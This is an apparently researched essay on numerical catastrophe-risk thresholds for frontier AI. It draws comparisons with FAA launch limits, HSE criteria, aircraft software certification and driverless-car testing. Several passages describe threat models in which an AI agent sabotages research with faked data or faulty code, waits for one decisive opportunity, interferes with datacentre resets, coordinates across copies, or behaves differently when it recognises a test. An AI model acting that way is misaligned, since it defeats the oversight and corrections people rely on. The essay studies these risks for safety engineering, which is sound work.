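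But the same limit gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor can easily control the overall estimate. They think the main objection to risk thresholds is that the risk is hard to estimate at all. Developers also object that a general-purpose technology, like electricity, has countless effects they can't foresee or control. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already deals with this problem by limiting the kinds of causation people are responsible for. A threshold could, for instance, cover an attack that someone carries out with a model's help but exclude the effects of unemployment.

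Whoever sets a threshold must also decide what period it covers and what to compare the risk with. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning but could miss a biological weapon that took three years to build. Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase. They would state it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If companies could also include their rivals' expected models in that comparison, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

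The acceptable level of risk should depend partly on the benefits, but Koessler and colleagues find little precedent for taking them into account. Maritime regulators used revenue to measure aviation's benefits, calculated the revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues note that revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

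For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. It could also leave a capability threshold unchanged despite too high a risk estimate, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible when estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. But it also restores much of the discretion that the risk threshold was supposed to remove, since a company will look hardest for flaws in the estimates that would stop a release. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. Letting a regulator also overrule the company's judgement of the estimate would reduce this problem.

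### What the law requires

As of late 2026, European and American law requires developers to decide how much risk is acceptable but does not specify a number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The model's developer must assess and reduce that risk, and can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

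According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the Code requires developers to set criteria for accepting a risk and to apply them with a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, capabilities the tests missed, and users who get around the safeguards. Developers must also give their reasons for releasing the model. They may express the risk as a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros, but they may also describe it only as "moderate", or as "unlikely" with "high" impact. The Code therefore does not require a numerical probability, and it sets no maximum.

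California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE's limit for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of one in 5,000 a year, while SB 53 does not define "material" as a numerical probability.

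New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", again without specifying a probability. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the bill closer to California's law. A developer could comply with all three sets of rules without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

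### What developers have committed to

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of the 12 developers that had published one by late 2025, using 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

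The companies did worse on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Only three got more than 10%.

| Company | Score for setting a risk tolerance | Harm it aims to prevent | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | Described outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | None |
| OpenAI | 16% | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
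| xAI | 13% | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None |

In terms of an F-N curve, some companies have chosen a number of deaths, N, but none has chosen a frequency, F. OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths is compatible with an annual limit of either one in a hundred or one in a billion. Google DeepMind sets no criteria for accepting the risk from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, because it considers its thresholds for these misaligned models exploratory. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had explained how it chose its risk tolerance, and hardly any had sought outside advice on it.

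These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company could score badly because its document was short, and a company could score well on detailed promises that it ignored. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third overall. But the finding that probabilities are missing does not depend on how anyone weighted the criteria.

When companies do use numbers, they mostly use them to describe capabilities. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders could in principle check whether a model had reached this point, but they could not tell from the threshold how likely OpenAI thinks a catastrophe would then be.

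Several companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, or how much it adds to existing risk. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had built an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own contribution would be small. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' products. They warn that the total risk could rise steadily without anyone noticing. Suppose a standard allows each release to add one in 10,000 to the yearly risk of catastrophe compared with the models already available. If ten companies each release four models a year, the yearly risk could rise by 0.4 percentage points in the first year, even if every release meets the standard.

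European transport regulators use a similar comparison, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. The comparison works for railways because the old trains have a long safety record and stay the same while engineers design the new ones. A frontier AI model that is a few months old has no long safety record and does not stay the same while developers build its successor.

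Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers often leave out the safety margins that the European Code requires, and generally decide on each risk separately without explaining how they would judge the total. A model could pass its tests for biology, hacking and loss of control while the three risks together exceeded what the company would accept. Aviation has less of this confusion because the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures.

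Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. These are closer to statements of residual risk because they account for safeguards as well as capabilities, but they still describe the risk in words rather than numbers. In a report that month on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged the risk that the model would sabotage human efforts in a way that led to catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. One reader could take that to mean one in 1,000 and another one in ten million. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, a risk of one in 1,000 would exceed HSE's upper limit for individual risk if it were a yearly figure, and one in ten million would still be ten times Russell's figure.

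## How would a yearly limit become a target for a learning agent?

No developer has set a numerical limit on catastrophe risk. Suppose a government did, and allowed AI systems together at most a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing an event that kills a million people. This illustrative limit allows one expected death a year, 100 times more than HSE's limit for 50-death accidents would allow if extended to million-death events with a slope of −1. Engineers would still have to work out which δ each agent needs.

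Turning a yearly limit into a target first requires knowing whose risk the limit covers. If a catastrophe killed a million people and everyone on Earth was equally likely to be a victim, each person would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying in it. A yearly limit of one in a million on each person's risk would therefore permit a 0.8% yearly chance of the catastrophe, so the government's limit has to apply to the catastrophe itself.

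The limit must also specify a period, a territory and a list of harms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be stricter if it covers a shorter period or fewer kinds of accident, because it then covers a smaller part of the overall risk. American reactor safety goals apply to people within a fixed distance of the plant, but a cyberattack can reach any connected computer, so a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world.

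### What the launch limits cover

American launch regulators have changed the scope of their limits several times. Until 2016, most rocket launches had to meet separate limits for falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast waves. Each limit was 30 × 10^-6 expected casualties (deaths or serious injuries among the public). The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with a single limit of 10^-4 expected casualties for all three hazards together.

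The old limits added up to 90 × 10^-6, so the new limit raised the total only slightly, although it is more than three times the old limit for each hazard. The larger change was that operators could now divide the total among the hazards as they liked. A launch with 80 × 10^-6 expected casualties from debris and none from the other hazards would have failed the old test but passes the new one. Anyone who applied the new figure to each hazard separately would permit three times the intended risk.

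The FAA loosened the limit further by stating it to one significant figure, so an estimate of 149 × 10^-6 rounds down and passes. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that this put the limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain to justify a second digit. For one Falcon 9 flight, two equally valid methods had given failure probabilities about 40% apart. Uncertainty that large is a good reason not to trust the second digit, but it could also justify a safety margin below the limit.

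A mission that reaches orbit and returns has one risk limit of 10^-4 for launch and another for reentry, while a suborbital flight has a single limit for the whole trip. SpaceX's Starship test flights came close to orbit, so the company asked for both limits. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024) granted the request, which doubled the permitted total to 2 × 10^-4. The agency reasoned that the chosen path would drop any debris in the Indian Ocean. This was safer than going to orbit, because a random return from orbit at that stage of Starship's development would have carried a risk 40 to 50 times the 10^-4 limit.

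A limit can also become stricter while its number stays the same. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026) complains that, under Part 450, the FAA started to count the risk to ships far from the launch site without raising the limit to account for it. According to the FAA (2026), Part 450 now governs all commercial launch licensing.

None of these limits caps the risk for a year. The FAA licensed more than 200 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025, according to the magazine Flying. If each had reached a limit of 10^-4 expected casualties, the year's total would have been at least 0.02, and more operations would raise it. The FAA suggested an annual risk budget for the whole industry, with a limit for each mission that depended on how much the rocket could carry. Members of the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee did not agree unanimously on any approach.

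Converting a yearly limit into a limit per launch requires an assumption about the number of launches per year, which can go out of date. The thresholds that protect critical assets, such as important satellites awaiting launch, are based on 33 launches a year at every site. The committee says this figure no longer fits busy sites such as Cape Canaveral. A per-action limit for AI could go out of date much faster, since a company can double its number of running copies in an afternoon.

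### From a year to a single action

A risk budget is a total permitted probability of catastrophe, divided among systems, periods or actions. As with the hazards of single decisions, the total risk is at most the sum of the shares.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) applies the idea within a company. For example, a developer that concentrates on coding ability might allot a larger share of its risk budget to cyberattacks, with experts advising on the benefits of each capability. Banerjee and Raju divide a single system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models, and propose continuous monitoring of how much of each share the system is using.

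The government's limit would have to be divided more times. If ten developers share the 10^-6 equally, each gets 10^-7 a year. If each developer runs ten systems, each system gets 10^-8. An agent with a mentor carries the mentor's risk plus the risk it adds, so each of these might get half, or 5 × 10^-9. Part of the budget should also cover the chance that the theorem's assumptions are false, which would make the other shares smaller.

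Now suppose that a system runs as a million copies, each of which takes 10,000 consequential actions a day. Together they take 3.65 × 10^12 actions a year. Even if this one system could use the government's entire limit, an even division would leave

10^-6 / (3.65 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^-19

per action. At that hazard, an agent that had acted once a second since the Big Bang would have had about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe by now. If the agent's excess may use only 5 × 10^-9, the figure drops to about 1.4 × 10^-21.

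Dividing the yearly limit evenly among actions is rarely best, because most actions, even consequential ones, could not kill a million people. If only one action in a billion could, the fleet would take 3,650 dangerous actions a year, and each could have a hazard of 2.7 × 10^-10. Engineers would then have to recognize the dangerous actions in advance, and the budget would have to include the risk from any they missed.

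The mentor's share of the risk budget is the hardest to meet. Suppose the mentor's choices lead to catastrophe once in a trillion decisions, far better than anyone could demonstrate for a human. Over the fleet's 3.65 trillion decisions, following the mentor perfectly would still lead to catastrophe with 97% probability. A company that wants to use the theorem of Plaut and colleagues should therefore first check whether the mentor's risk alone would exhaust the budget.

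### Copies that share a flaw

A million copies of one model run the same software, so they may all fail for the same reason. Let q be the probability that the model has a fatal flaw, and let f be the probability that a flawed copy causes the catastrophe on any one action. The risk over N actions is

q × (1 − (1 − f)^N),

which never exceeds q. Suppose q is one in a million and f is one in a billion. A flawed fleet would probably cause the catastrophe within hours and almost certainly within the year, so the yearly risk is one in a million and just meets the limit. Yet the average hazard per action, q × f, is 10^-15, more than 3,000 times the even share of 3 × 10^-19.

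Dividing the yearly limit evenly among actions is therefore much stricter than necessary in this case. It makes more sense to divide it among model versions, because each new version brings a new chance of a fatal flaw, while halving the number of copies would hardly change the risk. A developer that releases four versions a year could allow each a q of 2.5 × 10^-7.

Shared flaws also turn small accidents into large ones. If a million delivery robots each have a one-in-a-million chance per day of killing a pedestrian, and they fail independently, about one person dies each day. If that same daily chance is instead the chance of a faulty update that makes every robot kill someone, a million people die at once when it happens. The regulator would therefore also need a limit on societal risk for the fleet.

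Shared blind spots also weaken safeguards. If two independent reviewers each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, only one in a million gets past both. But if the reviewers are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, one in 1,000 may still get through.

### Early risk and open-ended deployments

Dividing a yearly budget evenly also assumes a constant hazard, but machines are often most dangerous when new. For a new rocket that has flown twice without failure, one FAA method estimates a 28% chance of failure on the next flight. Estimates for the Delta II, which had failed 9 times in 227 launches, were roughly 2% to 4%.

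Suppose an agent's hazard during its first billion actions is 1,000 times its later level. Those actions use up as much of the budget as a trillion later ones. A million copies that share what they learn would complete them in 2.4 hours, before anyone could investigate a near miss, while 10,000 copies would take ten days. Starting with fewer copies gives people time to notice a problem and stop, though it does not in itself make the first billion actions safer. The copies need to share what they learn because a copy learning alone would take 274 years to get through the dangerous phase.

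A yearly limit lets a company take the whole year's allowed risk in one day. A regulator could add a daily limit, or could decide that some extra risk at the start is worth accepting. The FAA notes that its guidance on aircraft engines already accepts short-term risks orders of magnitude above the long-term level. Such an allowance makes sense for a learning agent only if it expires, and if developers retrain the agent every month, it might always count as new.

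Some deployments have no planned end. Under a limit of 10^-6 a year, the chance of a catastrophe could reach about one in 10,000 over a century and one in two after 693,000 years. This may not matter for a product that its makers will replace in five years. For a harm that would affect every later generation, a government might prefer to fix the total risk for all time and give each year a shrinking share of it. For example, if year k gets 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total, the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to exactly 1. The hundredth year then gets less than a ten-thousandth of the total, so later operators must meet a far stricter standard than the first ones.

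Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs a horizon in advance, but a designer could run it in successive blocks, each twice as long as the last. Plaut and colleagues prove that their bound also holds for the sum of the agent's excess hazards, so the bounds for the blocks can be added. If one number describes each state and logarithmic factors are ignored, each block's bound is 0.79 times the previous one, and the total for any number of blocks is at most about 4.8 times the first block's bound. The agent's total excess hazard can therefore stay within a fixed limit forever if the first block is long enough. The mentor's own risk has no such limit unless the mentor's hazard also keeps falling.

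### How many questions are worth asking?

The ALARP rule would require an operator to keep reducing risk even after meeting the limit, until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For an agent with a mentor, the obvious precaution is to ask the mentor more questions.

Consider a smaller fleet of about 2,700 copies, which makes 10^10 decisions in a year. By the earlier formula, with one number per state and all constants set to 1, holding the agent's added risk to 10^-4 requires it to ask about 3.2% of the time. Holding it to 10^-6 requires 10%, or 6.8 × 10^8 more questions. If each question costs a dollar, the extra questions cost $680 million a year and reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe by 0.000099. The cost per catastrophe averted is

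$6.8 × 10^8 / 0.000099 ≈ $7 × 10^12.

If the catastrophe would kill a million people and regulators value each life at $10 million, averting it is worth $10 trillion, and the questions are worth their cost even without a disproportion factor. If it would kill a thousand people, averting it is worth $10 billion, and the questions cost nearly 700 times the benefit, which is grossly disproportionate by any factor that British regulators have suggested.

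An average over the whole reduction conceals how quickly the cost rises.

| Reduction in added risk | Extra questions | Cost per catastrophe averted |
|---|---|---|
| From 10^-4 to 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^8 | $2.7 trillion |
| From 10^-5 to 10^-6 | 4.4 × 10^8 | $49 trillion |

For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the first step is clearly worthwhile. The second costs almost five times its benefit, so an operator would have to take it if the disproportion factor were 10 but could refuse if it were 3. With a factor of 10, the cost of a further small reduction becomes grossly disproportionate once δ falls to about 2 × 10^-6. Without a disproportion factor, the cost exceeds the benefit once δ falls below about 1.3 × 10^-5. Cheaper questions would lower both thresholds, making them about 40 times smaller if each question cost one cent.

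For a thousand deaths, even a factor of 10 would let the operator stop at a risk of about 5 × 10^-4. HSE's 50-death limit, extended to a thousand deaths, is 10^-5 a year, and expense does not normally excuse an operator from meeting an upper limit. The limit would then determine the number of questions, and ALARP would require no more.

The calculation also assumes that asking the mentor questions is the best use of the money, but questions reduce only the risk the agent adds to the mentor's own. If the mentor's risk is 10^-4, lowering the added risk from 10^-4 to 10^-6 cuts the total by only about half. Paying for a second mentor to check the first might reduce it more.

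To hold its added risk to 10^-6 over the year, the fleet of a million copies would ask a mentor on 2.3% of its decisions, which is about 230 million questions a day. If each mentor answered 500 questions a day, the company would have to employ about 460,000 mentors.

### Making single errors harmless

Another approach is to arrange the deployment so that no single action can do much damage. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize resources from people.

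Christiano's formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that a single output can change the expected value of the future, assuming that the AI behaves as intended from then on. The second, k, is the latency, or the number of steps before training on a decision can influence later ones. The goal is for the AI's total value over T decisions to fall short of a well-behaved model's by no more than the order of

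ρk√T.

The shortfall can be split into one loss per decision, because ρ measures each decision's effect assuming everything afterwards goes well. If developers keep retraining the model on the decisions it faces, it may do badly for a while whenever conditions change, but then it adapts. Standard theory proves a bound of this kind for convex losses, where any local minimum is the best possible solution. Neural networks lack this property, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect them to behave similarly.

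Suppose a scheduling assistant gives 3.65 million answers a year, a bad answer costs at most $1, and its developers retrain it every 100 answers. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound is about $191,000, compared with $3.65 million if every answer were bad. Sublinear regret is acceptable here because nothing the assistant does can cause a catastrophe. If one output could destroy everything of value, ρ would equal the whole amount at stake, and the bound would permit total loss from the first step.

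Low-stakes decisions can still add up to a disaster. Christiano describes a world so full of safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, the situation can deteriorate through steps that each look harmless.

Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving apply the low-stakes condition to a specific deployment in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written for the UK AI Security Institute. An AI company gives research questions to an agent in an offline datacentre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, for instance through faked data or faulty code.

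The developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a simulated human judge decides who wins. If training works as intended, at most a fraction ε′ of the agent's outputs are wrong. Retraining during deployment then keeps its error rate below a slightly higher level, ε. The last part of the argument is that effective sabotage would require at least Z bad actions, more than an agent with that error rate could take in one run.

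Buhl and colleagues also give a continuous version, in which the total loss is of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term is Christiano's loss from adapting, and the second comes from errors that training never removes. With an ε′ of 0.1%, the second term adds only $3,650 a year for the scheduling assistant. But this term grows in proportion to T and overtakes the first after 10^10 answers, so the guaranteed average loss per answer never falls below ρε′.

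A disaster can be extremely unlikely if it requires many errors. Suppose a run consists of 10,000 actions, each action has a 0.1% chance of being wrong (ε), and a disaster requires 50 errors (Z). The agent makes ten errors per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more in a run is about 2 × 10^-19. But an agent could have the same average by getting everything right in 999 runs and everything wrong in the next. The chance of sabotage in a given run would then be one in 1,000.

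Buhl and colleagues guard against part of this problem by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible, as if an expert saboteur had chosen it. Their argument also requires isolated runs. An agent that could continue a plan from one run to the next would accumulate 50 errors in about five runs. It might interfere with the reset, or its successive copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system. Retraining could also make the agent more capable, so it would need fewer bad actions to succeed. A company would therefore need to reserve part of its risk budget for the chance that the datacentre's isolation fails or that Z is smaller than its engineers believe.

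If a single error is enough, Z is 1, and an agent that makes ten errors per run is almost certain to cause the disaster in its first run. Retraining cannot prevent this, because it corrects an error only after the agent has made it. An agent that behaves well until it has one decisive opportunity makes no earlier errors for its developers to correct. Buhl and colleagues therefore say that the argument works only in low-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in such settings.

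They suggest training the agent on candidate actions before it carries any of them out, and having it generate many candidates to reduce the loss further. This might keep the error rate down, but they acknowledge that it would not fully solve the problem of a single fatal action. They also think it plausible that people judge the most serious errors more reliably, so most undetected errors would be minor. They are far from confident in either idea. For now, they think low-stakes deployment is most directly useful for early, carefully contained systems that do the research needed to make later ones safe.

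## Can anyone show that a learning system meets such a target?

The most direct way to check a failure rate is to run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose an agent fails with a constant probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, this chance falls to about 5% after three million trials. Testers who see no failures in three million trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of trials needed is about 3/p. If one failure occurs, the testers need about 4.7 million trials instead.

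A thousand delivery robots make three million decisions in three days, enough to test whether the hazard is below one in a million per decision. But at that hazard, each robot would still have a 31% chance of killing someone within a year. To show that a robot's yearly risk is below one in a million, its owners would need three million robot-years without a death. The government limit imagined earlier, on events that kill a million people, covers all the world's AI systems together, so each year provides only one trial. Testing whether that limit is met would take three million years, no matter how many copies were running.

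### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aviation ran into this problem decades ago, when computers took over flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testers can conclude from a perfect record. They proved that someone who starts with no information, and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it a probability of

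t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 perfect hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the testers must first watch a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

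In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock did the same arithmetic for driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to drive them about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

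Waymo's driverless fleet has since grown far beyond 100 cars. EVWire (2026) reports that it had driven more than 220 million miles by the company's March 2026 update and was adding more than 4 million a week. At that rate, it would have passed RAND's 275 million by the middle of the year. But RAND's figure assumes that nobody dies, and Waymo accumulated its miles over several years, in several cities and with changing software.

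For less severe harm, the evidence is already good. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer in Atlanta after only 5.4 million miles. But over the same distance there, a typical human driver would average about 1.2 crashes that cause serious or fatal injuries and have a 30% chance of causing none, so a perfect record on such crashes would prove little.

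Waymo also collected these miles by carrying passengers. Nobody knew its rate of injury crashes this well before the cars went into service, and the public bore the risk while the company measured it. That may be a reasonable way to learn about car crashes, but it can't work for a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to continue the trial.

### Extrapolating from common failures

Testers can't wait for rare failures, so they try to predict them from common ones. For ordinary software, they use reliability growth models. They run a program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again, and extend the trend in the times between failures.

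Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years.

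Butler and Finelli extended such trends for six experimental programs until the predicted failure rate was low enough for an aircraft. Testers would have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug they had to remove to reach that rate.

Unlike these testers, developers of language models can estimate the chance of a particular dangerous answer to a given prompt even if the model never gives it during testing. They can do this because the model generates each word by sampling from a set of probabilities that they can read. Suppose the worst of 100 test prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such an answer, the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100 million, and the worst of 10,000 has a chance of one in 10 million. If the trend continues, the worst of a billion prompts will have a chance of 1%. Testing 10,000 prompts would then have given developers a useful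 warning about a service that handles a billion, even if the model gave no dangerous answers in the test.

The forecast's warning is more trustworthy than an all-clear would be. The forecast extends the trend by a factor of 100,000, assumes that real users resemble the people who wrote the test prompts, and covers only the answers that developers thought to look for. When an agent carries out a long plan over several days, there is no single catastrophic output whose probability anyone could calculate in advance.

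### When the system has changed since the test

All of these calculations assume that the system being tested is the one people will use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair breaks this assumption, because a programmer who fixes one fault may introduce a worse one, and nobody can put a limit on how much worse. For a safety-critical program, cautious testers can therefore rely only on the failure-free time since the last fix.

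A learning agent changes itself after every few decisions. If a company retrains its agent once a month, three million trials with the January version are at best indirect evidence about the February one. Butler and Finelli note that if a system's failure probability varies with time, testers have to measure it separately at each time of interest, which takes even more testing than measuring a constant probability.

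The company could freeze the agent after testing and give up further learning, or it could test the learning rule instead of the trained agent. Each trial would then be a complete run, in which a new copy starts from nothing and learns until the end of the planned deployment, so the results would stay relevant however much each copy changes. But showing a failure probability below one in a million would take three million complete runs, almost certainly in a simulator. Fiedler and colleagues saw no unsafe trial in 10,000 simulated runs, which can only establish a failure probability below about 3 in 10,000, and only for the one artificial function they used.

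The test conditions must also match those of real use. Testers can do this for a thermostat by reproducing the range of temperatures it will face. But an agent that can recognize a test may behave differently during it, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

### What a proof adds

A theorem seems to avoid these difficulties because it covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including those no tester has tried. But its failure probability, δ, applies only if the assumptions are true. The total risk is at most

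δ + P(assumptions fail) × P(catastrophe if they fail).

With δ at one in a million and the other two probabilities at 1% each, the total is 0.000001 + 0.0001, or about one in 10,000. Lowering δ to one in a trillion would still leave the total at about one in 10,000.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

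One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, although the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

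Their test case is CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. Suppose the argument for that figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a billion. The total probability of disaster is then about 10^-12, and 10^-40 is too small to affect it noticeably. A probability of 10^-12 is roughly HSE's limit when extended to everyone on Earth, and a thousand times Kent's limit.

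Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it pushes the probability up. A flawed argument could also have overestimated the risk, but there is almost no room below the estimate. They answer the objection that some doubt always remains by saying that a second, independent argument reduces it. The physicists at Brookhaven followed this strategy when they combined theoretical arguments with evidence from the Moon's survival.

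A proof about a learning agent concerns a formal description of the agent and its surroundings, and no proof can establish that the description fits the real world. This fit, rather than the mathematics, is usually the weakest part of the guarantee. Littlewood and Strigini raised this objection in 1993. They also worried about mistakes in the proof itself, but computer proof checkers have nearly eliminated that risk. A bridge designer allows for differences between the description and reality by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require. Software has no clear equivalent of extra strength, because it fails on unusual combinations of events rather than under heavy loads. If the assumption of local generalization is false on one street corner, the theorem of Plaut and colleagues offers no margin of safety there.

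### How regulators certify what they cannot test

Passengers nevertheless fly safely on aircraft whose required failure rate nobody could have tested. Engineers reach such figures partly by dividing an untestable probability into testable ones. They do this with a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years, and each of its two emergency pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in a million attempts, so the reactor loses all cooling once in 100 million years. No one can watch a reactor for that long, but engineers can test each pump's failure rate by starting it 3,000 times. If a single cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of oil, disables both pumps once in 10,000 attempts, the accident becomes about 100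 times more likely.

Redundancy of this kind works much less well for software. Manufacturers can have separate teams write two versions of a program, but Littlewood and Strigini report that the gain in experiments was much smaller than independent failures would imply. The versions tend to fail together because some situations are harder than others. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each version fails in a random tenth of those and never elsewhere. Each version then fails once in 1,000 situations. Both fail together once in 10,000 situations, whereas independent failures would coincide once in a million.

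Regulators therefore don't ask for a tested failure rate for flight software. Littlewood and Strigini note that the limit of 10^-9 per flight-hour excludes software faults. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) reports that the official documents allow manufacturers of complex designs to rely on thorough design and checking instead of statistics. IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also states that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

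A development method's good record gives less assurance about its next product than it might seem to. Suppose a method has produced n products, and all of them reached the required reliability. Someone who started with no opinion about the method's success rate should put the chance that the next product will also reach it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, that still leaves a nearly 5% chance that the next product will fall short. Even this estimate is too optimistic for AI developers unless they know that their 20 earlier models reached the required reliability.

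### Starting from a justified belief

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how engineers can still justify putting an aircraft into service. Good design and careful checking may make them 95% confident that a system has no critical faults. Under conservative Bayesian inference, they keep that belief but assume the worst about everything they don't know, including how often a fault would cause a failure. If the system then runs for n hours without failing, its chance of running for another n hours without failing is at least 98.7%, compared with 50% without any prior belief.

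The remaining doubt matters more than the official target. Bishop and colleagues take a system that its makers claim will fail at most once in a billion uses. Suppose they are 99% sure of the claim, and the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 if they are wrong. The risk on the next use is then at most

0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5,

which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. The same authors cite the Boeing 737 MAX in Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, as a recent reminder that an elaborate certification process can approve a claim that turns out to be wrong.

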